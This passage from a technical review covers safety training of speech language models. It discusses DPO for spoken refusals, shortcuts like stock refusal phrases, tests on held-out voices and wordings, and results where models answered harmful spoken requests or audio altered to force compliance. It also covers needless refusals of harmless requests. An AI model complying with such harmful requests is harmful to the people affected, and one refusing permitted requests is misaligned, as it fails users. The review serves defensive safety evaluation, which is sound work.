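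*Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) aims for answers that sound natural when spoken. Its rating scale gives low marks for refusing harmless queries, which is a simple precaution for any preference dataset. But preference training for general quality doesn't guarantee safety. Qwen2-Audio's final training included DPO, according to the survey of speech models, yet before any repair the model still answered many of the harmful spoken questions used by Yang, Qu and colleagues.

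No published experiment appears to have trained a speech model on recordings of harmful requests with both supervised training and DPO, and measured how often the model complies with harmful requests and refuses harmless ones. The case for using DPO to restore refusals therefore rests mainly on the assumption that results from text models carry over to speech, and the text evidence on over-refusal is mixed. A fair test would start from one supervised checkpoint and continue training it in three ways, each with the same recordings and a comparable amount of training: more supervised training on the preferred responses, DPO with harmful pairs only, and DPO with harmful and harmless pairs.

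### Shortcuts and side effects

Refusals are usually much shorter than harmful answers, so the model can learn to prefer short responses in general, although pairs that contain a long helpful answer and a short needless refusal counteract this. The loss can also improve while the opening words of a harmful answer, where the model commits to answering, hardly change. If the harmful answer in the worked pair has 150 tokens, a log-ratio of −3 requires each token's probability to fall by only about 2% on average.

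Wu and colleagues divide each log-ratio by the response's length, |y|:

$$m_{\text{LN}}=\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid a,x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid a,x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid a,x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid a,x)}$$

If the refusal has 25 tokens, the margin for the worked pair is now 0.1 × (2/25 + 3/150) = 0.01, and the loss is 0.688, barely below its starting value. Restoring the margin to 0.5 would require a β of 5. A β value from ordinary DPO therefore can't be reused with the length-normalised version.

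The model can also take a shortcut by learning a stock phrase. If every preferred response to a harmful request opens with "I can't help" and no rejected one does, the model can satisfy most pairs by learning the opening alone. It might then apologise and give the harmful detail anyway. Such answers make good rejected responses, and Feng and colleagues' results for SALMONN suggest that some speech models produce many of them. Varying the preferred openings would also help, but the Index result is a reason to take the variants from the model's own samples.

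Both responses in a preference pair answer the same recording, so the voice can't explain why one is preferred. The model can still learn to associate certain voices with refusal across pairs, as in supervised training, unless harmful and harmless requests use the same voices. Even then, refusals learned from synthetic voices may not carry over to human speakers, and training repeatedly on a small set of examples adds to that risk. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports severe overfitting in the safety training of text models and links it to uneven learning of the preferred and rejected responses.

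DPO can also damage speech tasks that don't appear in the preference pairs. Its loss compares the model with the reference model only on the responses in the training data, so it doesn't penalise a decline in transcription or translation. Mixing in ordinary speech examples, trained with a supervised loss, limits this damage, as in any repair stage. Applying the same supervised loss to the preferred refusals would counter likelihood displacement.

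*WavAlign* (2026) found that in models that produce speech, preference updates can also weaken the training signal for meaning and make the generated sound drift. When Wu and colleagues included Moshi's audio tokens in the loss, training became unstable and performance was poor, so they computed the loss on the text tokens alone.

Guo and colleagues offer a control that works after training. They kept the DPO update in its own LoRA adapter, separate from the supervised one:

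$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r_{\text{LoRA}}}\Delta W_{\text{SFT}}+\gamma\,\frac{\alpha}{r_{\text{LoRA}}}\Delta W_{\text{DPO}}$$

W₀ is the original weight matrix and the two ΔW terms are the learned updates. Guo and colleagues trained with γ = 1, but at that strength the model sometimes produced less coherent and less faithful transcripts, so they ran it with γ = 0.25. In a safety repair, the developer could try several values of γ without retraining and measure harmful answers, needless refusals and transcription errors at each one.

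## Testing on unseen voices, phrasings and recording conditions

A model trained on spoken refusals may refuse every harmful recording in its training set without having learned to refuse harmful speech in general. It could have learned to recognise a few hundred sentences, the sound of one synthesiser, or the vocabulary of one kind of harm. To tell which of these it learned, a developer needs some test recordings that differ from the training data in one known way and others that differ in several.

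### What to hold out

The developer should divide the written requests into training and test sets before rewording or recording them. If each request has ten recordings and the developer sets aside a tenth of all recordings at random, almost every test recording will have the same words as a training recording in another voice, and a model that has memorised the words will pass the test.

Reworded training requests test whether the model still refuses when the phrasing changes. Some should turn questions into commands, a change that weakened refusals in Bianchi and colleagues' text models. Entirely new requests from harm categories covered in training also test whether the model refuses requests whose content it hasn't seen.

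Leaving a whole category of harmful requests out of training is the hardest test on the text side. It shows whether training on fraud and weapons also restores refusals about, say, stalking. Each omitted category needs its own training run and a comparison with the model before the repair, which may already have refused those requests.

The developer can test on speakers, accents and TTS systems held out of training, and on human recordings. The developer can also vary recording conditions, such as background noise, room echo and telephone compression, while keeping the voice and words the same.

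If all the new wordings come in new voices, a failure could be due to either. Every wording therefore has to appear in every voice. Write h for the harmful-response rate, with one subscript for the wording and one for the voice, each either trained (T) or new (N). The effect of a new wording is h_NT − h_TT, and the effect of a new voice is h_TN − h_TT. Whatever these two don't explain is the interaction:

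$$\text{interaction}=h_{NN}-h_{NT}-h_{TN}+h_{TT}$$

Suppose the failure rate is 1% for trained wordings in trained voices, 3% when only the wording is new, 5% when only the voice is new, and 16% when both are new. Adding the separate effects of 2 and 4 points to the 1% baseline gives 7%, so the other 9 points come from the interaction between voice and wording. A test that changed one thing at a time would miss those 9 points, which are most of the increase, and real users usually combine a new voice with new wording.

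Harmless counterparts of the harmful requests should be tested in the same voices and recording conditions. Otherwise, a model that has learned to refuse every request in an angry voice will appear to handle angry harmful requests well. In *AOR-Bench*, Yang and colleagues expanded 500 recordings of harmless requests that sound harmful to 3,000 by varying the speaker's gender, emotion and speed. The effects on over-refusal differed between models.

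### Why a new voice from the same synthesiser is a weak test

Voices from one TTS system come from the same software, so they can share pronunciation, rhythm, a clean background and any faint artefacts. A model that has learned to refuse partly in response to those traits will pass a test with a new voice from the same system.

No study seems to have measured this for refusals, but there is evidence from speech recognition. Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Twins*, made sets of synthetic copies of 507 Turkish recordings and checked how well each set predicted speech recognisers' error rates on real speech. A set read in built-in voices of the XTTS synthesiser predicted them as well as about 9 randomly chosen real recordings would. Choosing the built-in voice closest in pitch to each real speaker lowered that number to 5.

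Other changes mattered more. The team cloned each speaker's voice from a different recording, and separately gave the synthetic speech the frequency balance, background noise, loudness and compression of the real recording. The table shows how many real recordings each version was worth, averaged over six recognisers:

| Synthesiser | Built-in voice | Built-in voice, real recording conditions | Cloned speaker | Cloned speaker, real recording conditions |
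|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS | 9 | 45 | 32 | 19 |
| Chatterbox | 56 | 26 | 21 | 122 |
| VoxCPM2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

Changing the synthesiser moved the figure from 9 to 56 or to 2, a much larger shift than changing the built-in voice. Some of these estimates are rough, such as the 122, which has a 95% interval of 49 to 239 and falls to 70 with 19 recognisers. The experiment measured transcription errors, which may not follow the same pattern as refusals, but it still supports holding out a whole TTS system and treating a new voice from a system already used as a minor variation.

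VoxCPM2's voice clones best matched real speech in which sentences were hard to recognise, but they were so clear that the error rate was 10 points too low. A refusal test that uses synthetic speech could likewise find the right weak spots but underestimate how often the model fails on them. Adding standard noise to the synthetic speech doesn't fully solve this. With Piper, another synthesiser, noise and echo brought the overall error rate close to that of real speech but made the match for individual sentences worse.

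### Human recordings

Several studies have found small differences between audio-language models' results on synthetic and human speech. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) had three people record 100 mathematics questions. Qwen2-Audio's baseline score was 47% on the synthetic versions and 47%, 49% and 51% on the human ones. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) had models judge spoken replies. Replacing the user's synthetic speech with human speech left each model's pattern of results almost unchanged, with a rank correlation above 0.9.

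In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang and colleagues repeated four tests with human recordings of the same scripts. In these tests the words are harmless and only the voice or the background signals a risk, such as a child listening. Average scores rose in three tests and fell in the fourth, by about three points each time.

None of these comparisons between synthetic and human speech covered refusals of plainly harmful requests and, more importantly, none used a model that had just been trained to refuse synthetic speech. If such training ties refusals to traits of the synthesiser, the gap between synthetic and human speech could be much larger than in an ordinary model. A repaired model therefore needs its own test with human voices.

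*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest relevant collection. Fifty-two researchers read harmful or stereotyping sentences aloud in English, French, German, Italian or Spanish, and typed a short follow-up question for each. The team also paired fully typed versions of the requests with recordings of silence, background noise or a babble of voices. They tested eight models and counted both harmful and borderline answers.

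Speech was the most vulnerable form of input, with harmful or borderline answers to between 10% and 44% of requests, depending on the model. But the spoken requests were split between audio and text, a format Qwen2-Audio also had trouble with in the SEA experiments, so the voice may not be the whole cause. More surprisingly, recordings without speech, which contained no information about the request, raised the rate above that for text alone in most of the open models, by up to 20 points in Voxtral. Any test of a repair should therefore include a typed request with a silent clip attached, a control that is easy to add.

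Phi-4-Multimodal, whose spoken safety training used only synthetic voices, gave harmful or borderline answers to up to 44% of the requests in *RedVox*. In Microsoft's own test, the rate of harmful answers to speech was 3.25%. The two tests differ in much more than the voices, since *RedVox* includes stereotypes and counts borderline answers. The gap therefore doesn't show that the training failed on human speech, but it does show that a developer's own test can be a poor guide to results on another test.

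Synthetic speech may instead overstate the effect of accents. Earlier work with synthetic accents reported strong effects, but Savoldi and colleagues found that differences between native and non-native English speakers were negligible or not statistically significant in five of the eight models. Only 18 people contributed English recordings, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The clearest difference was in GPT-realtime-2, which more often misunderstood non-native speakers and gave harmless answers to the wrong question. Savoldi and colleagues label such answers "safe by accident" and separate them from refusals.

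Quality filters can also hide accent problems by keeping the clips most likely to confuse a speech model out of the test. Wang and colleagues discarded synthetic clips when a speech recogniser got more than 5% of the words wrong, which removed 9.2% of the African English clips and 6.8% of the Indian English ones. A developer who filters should report the share of clips removed for each accent and have people listen to the rejected clips.

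Human recordings of harmful requests are hard to collect. Only half of the *RedVox* volunteers agreed to release their recordings, which left 26 voices, and 61.5% were uncomfortable releasing recordings of themselves saying harmful things. Many also felt more responsible for what they said aloud than for what they typed. A developer can avoid part of this problem by keeping the recordings private. It also makes sense to save human voices for new requests, where they are most useful as a test, and to have the same people record the benign counterparts.

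### Emotion, accent and delivery

Feng and colleagues ran the most thorough study of how delivery affects refusals. They used 8,320 emotional and neutral clips of the 520 AdvBench instructions, with clips of the same instruction differing only in delivery. They gave the clips to ten models, with a written prompt to respond to the speech. They counted the answers that lacked a stock refusal phrase, and separately had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was harmful.

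All figures are percentages. The last two columns give the deliveries with the lowest and highest rates of harmful answers.

| Model | Not refused, text | Not refused, neutral speech | Harmful, text | Harmful, neutral speech | Harmful, lowest | Harmful, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.96 | 6.92 | 2.31 | 1.54 | 1.15 (angry) | 2.76 (sad) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.92 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.13 (angry) | 0.38 (sad) |
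| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.69 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 0.38 | 0.38 (neutral, angry) | 1.03 (fearful) |
| SALMONN 7B | 19.81 | 82.69 | 23.65 | 34.23 | 21.73 (fearful) | 34.23 (neutral) |
| SALMONN 13B | 30.38 | 79.62 | 48.46 | 72.88 | 70.77 (angry) | 81.03 (disgusted) |
| Typhoon-audio | 56.35 | 84.23 | 45.19 | 64.04 | 64.04 (neutral) | 71.79 (angry) |
| SpeechGPT | 8.85 | 34.62 | 19.04 | 17.50 | 12.82 (angry) | 17.50 (neutral) |
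| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.15 | 5.19 | 1.15 | 3.27 | 3.14 (sad) | 8.01 (angry) |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 2.88 | 3.65 | 2.12 | 1.73 | 1.73 (neutral) | 3.14 (disgusted, happy) |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 1.92 | 8.46 | 1.35 | 3.08 | 2.76 (angry) | 4.81 (disgusted) |

Both measures are needed because a model can fail to refuse a request and still give a harmless answer. Qwen2-Audio failed to refuse 5 of 520 typed requests (0.96%) and 36 of 520 neutral spoken ones (6.92%), but its harmful answers fell from 12 for typed requests to 8 for spoken ones. GPT-4o therefore considered its answers to at least 28 of the 36 unrefused spoken requests harmless. Nearly half of SALMONN 7B's answers to neutral speech were neither refusals nor harmful. On average across all deliveries, nine of the ten models failed to refuse spoken requests more often than typed ones, but only six gave harmful answers more often.

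The emotion that most often led to harmful answers differed between models. Anger led to them most often in Typhoon-audio and MiniCPM-o-2.6, but least often, or tied for least often, in six others, so a developer can't test one emotion as the hard case and skip the rest.

Feng and colleagues also compared intensities for the emotion that produced the most harmful answers in each model. They concluded that medium intensity often carries the most risk, as it did in five of the ten models. Some of the differences are tiny, such as Qwen2-Audio's 12, 18 and 13 harmful answers to mildly, moderately and strongly sad requests. The largest effect was at strong intensity, in MiniCPM-o-2.6, which gave 18 harmful answers to mildly angry requests, 19 to moderately angry ones and 88 to strongly angry ones. SALMONN 13B was safest at medium intensity.

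The study tested existing models rather than a repair, and it included no harmless requests. But its design could easily be used to test a repair. Running the same matched clips before and after training would show whether the repair makes refusals consistent across emotions or works only on neutral speech.

Aloufi and colleagues tested fewer models but varied more features of the voice. They made 48 spoken versions of each of 350 harmless and 350 harmful prompts, using male and female speakers, six English accents, and neutral, happy, sad and angry speech at several intensities. They then measured how much the severity of a model's response to the same words, from refusal to fully harmful, changed with the voice. Of the two models, Phi-4-Multimodal's responses varied less overall, but its responses to African accents differed noticeably from those to English and American ones. Qwen2-Audio's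 responses differed most between Indian accents and American or Australian ones. Among emotions, responses to sad voices differed most from those to angry and happy ones.

Both models kept a neutral, professional tone on harmless prompts. On harmful ones, Phi-4-Multimodal tended to sound dismissive and Qwen2-Audio tended to moralise, so testing only harmless prompts would have missed these differences. All the speech was synthetic, and the judge's safety labels were only moderately reliable, so the accent results need confirmation with real speakers before anyone bases a repair on them.

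### Training evidence with altered recordings

*Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats* (Alexos, Peri and colleagues, 2025) is the one direct test of whether training on spoken refusals holds up when someone deliberately alters the audio. The researchers trained speech models built on two FLAN-T5 text models, with 800 million and 3 billion parameters. They took harmful questions and safe responses from four text sources and used two text-to-speech systems to read each question in 2 to 26 voices, which produced 6,600 recordings, about four hours of speech. They also used 160,000 spoken questions with helpful answers, about 150 hours, from public instruction data.

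In adversarial training, developers make small changes to the sound of each harmful recording and train the model to refuse it anyway. A listener would barely notice the changes, which are chosen with full access to the model to push it towards complying. Alexos and colleagues alternated one pass of this training with one pass over the ordinary questions, to keep the model helpful. For comparison, they trained another version on the unaltered harmful recordings.

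Results for the larger model, in per cent:

| Training | Safe answers, unaltered speech | Safe answers, strongest alterations | Relevant answers, strongest alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 59.1 | 12.1 | 78 |
| Spoken refusals | 97.0 | 48.5 | 83 |
| Spoken refusals, adversarial training | 100.0 | 71.2 | 86 |

Most of the improvement on unaltered speech came from training on ordinary spoken refusals, which cut harmful answers from 27 of 66 test recordings to 2. Adversarial training helped when the audio had been altered, but the smaller model still gave safe answers to only 33.3% of the altered recordings at best, up from 7.6% with ordinary safety training.

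The gain also depended on the number of ordinary, harmless questions. With 25,000 instead of 160,000, adversarial training left the larger model at 18.2%, well below the 48.5% from spoken refusals alone. The smaller model did best with 50,000. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the alterations because the comparison version had no ordinary questions in its final stage.

The relevance scores, which Alexos and colleagues present as a sign that the models stayed useful, don't show how often the models refuse harmless requests. They measure whether an answer addresses the question, and they appear to come from the same altered harmful recordings.

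The 66 test recordings came from the same synthetic collection as the training data. The paper calls them unseen, but doesn't say whether the same questions appeared in training in other voices. The judge, another language model, flagged only 65% of the answers that human annotators considered unsafe. The results are good evidence that models can learn spoken refusals from a few hours of synthetic speech, but weak evidence that the refusals extend to new synthesisers or human speakers.

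### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a repaired model answers none of 520 independent harmful requests. If its true harmful-response rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^520. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{520}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/520}\approx 0.0057$$

The true rate of harmful answers could therefore still be close to 0.6%, or about six per thousand such requests. With only 66 recordings, as in Alexos and colleagues' test, the upper limit is 4.4%, so the difference between their 97% and 100% results means little. The limit is higher still if the judge misses harmful answers. If it catches only 65% of them, the true rate could be as high as about 0.9% even when it finds none in 520 requests.

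The calculation assumes independent requests. Ten voices reading the same 52 requests also give 520 recordings, but a model that refuses a request in one voice will probably refuse it in the others. If each request has m recordings and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes for two recordings of the same request, the n recordings are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 520 recordings in ten voices, this gives:

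| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent requests | Upper limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 274 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 52 | 5.6% |

A test without failures provides no information about ρ, so the developer has to estimate it from the model before the repair or assume its worst-case value.

A test with too few voices can miss faults that affect only some speakers. If a fault affected a quarter of all speakers, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. With 30 speakers, the chance falls to about 0.02%. Extra voices therefore help find faults that depend on the speaker, but they can't replace extra requests.

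To compare two voices, it's best to use the same requests in both and look only at those with different outcomes. If the outcomes differ for ten requests, and nine of those fail only in the new voice, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. With many voices per request, a bootstrap works better, as long as it resamples whole requests with all their recordings.

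### Reading the pattern of failures

The explanations in the table are likely but unproven, and each assumes the developer ran the same test before the repair. Asking the model to transcribe a failed recording is a good first check for mishearing.

| Test outcome | Likely fault | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with typed and spoken requests that the original backbone refused | The backbone has forgotten its refusals | Text replay |
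| Refuses typed requests but complies when they are spoken | Refusal doesn't carry over to speech | Spoken safety data |
| Refuses typed requests but complies when a silent clip is attached | Audio input weakens refusal, whatever it contains | Refusals of typed requests with unrelated audio |
| Refuses audio alone but complies when a written prompt is added | Training used only one format | Both formats, with varied prompts |
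| Refuses in trained voices only | Refusal depends on particular speakers | More voices, shared with harmless requests |
| Refuses any voice from the trained synthesiser, but not other systems or people | Refusal depends on traits of the synthesiser | Another TTS system and some human speech |
| Refuses trained wordings only, in any voice | The model has memorised sentences | More distinct requests, reworded |
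| Refuses new requests only in trained harm categories | The training covered too few kinds of harm | More categories |
| Fails mainly when voice and wording are both new | Refusal is weak and each change erodes it | New wordings and voices combined in training |
| Fails in noise or in some accents, with wrong transcripts | The model mishears the request | Better speech recognition before more refusals |
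| Gives harmless answers to the wrong question | Misunderstanding passes for safety | A separate score for comprehension |
| Refuses benign counterparts in every voice | Refusal depends on topic words | More benign counterparts |
| Refuses harmless requests in some voices only | The voice has become a cue for refusal | The same voices for harmful and harmless requests |
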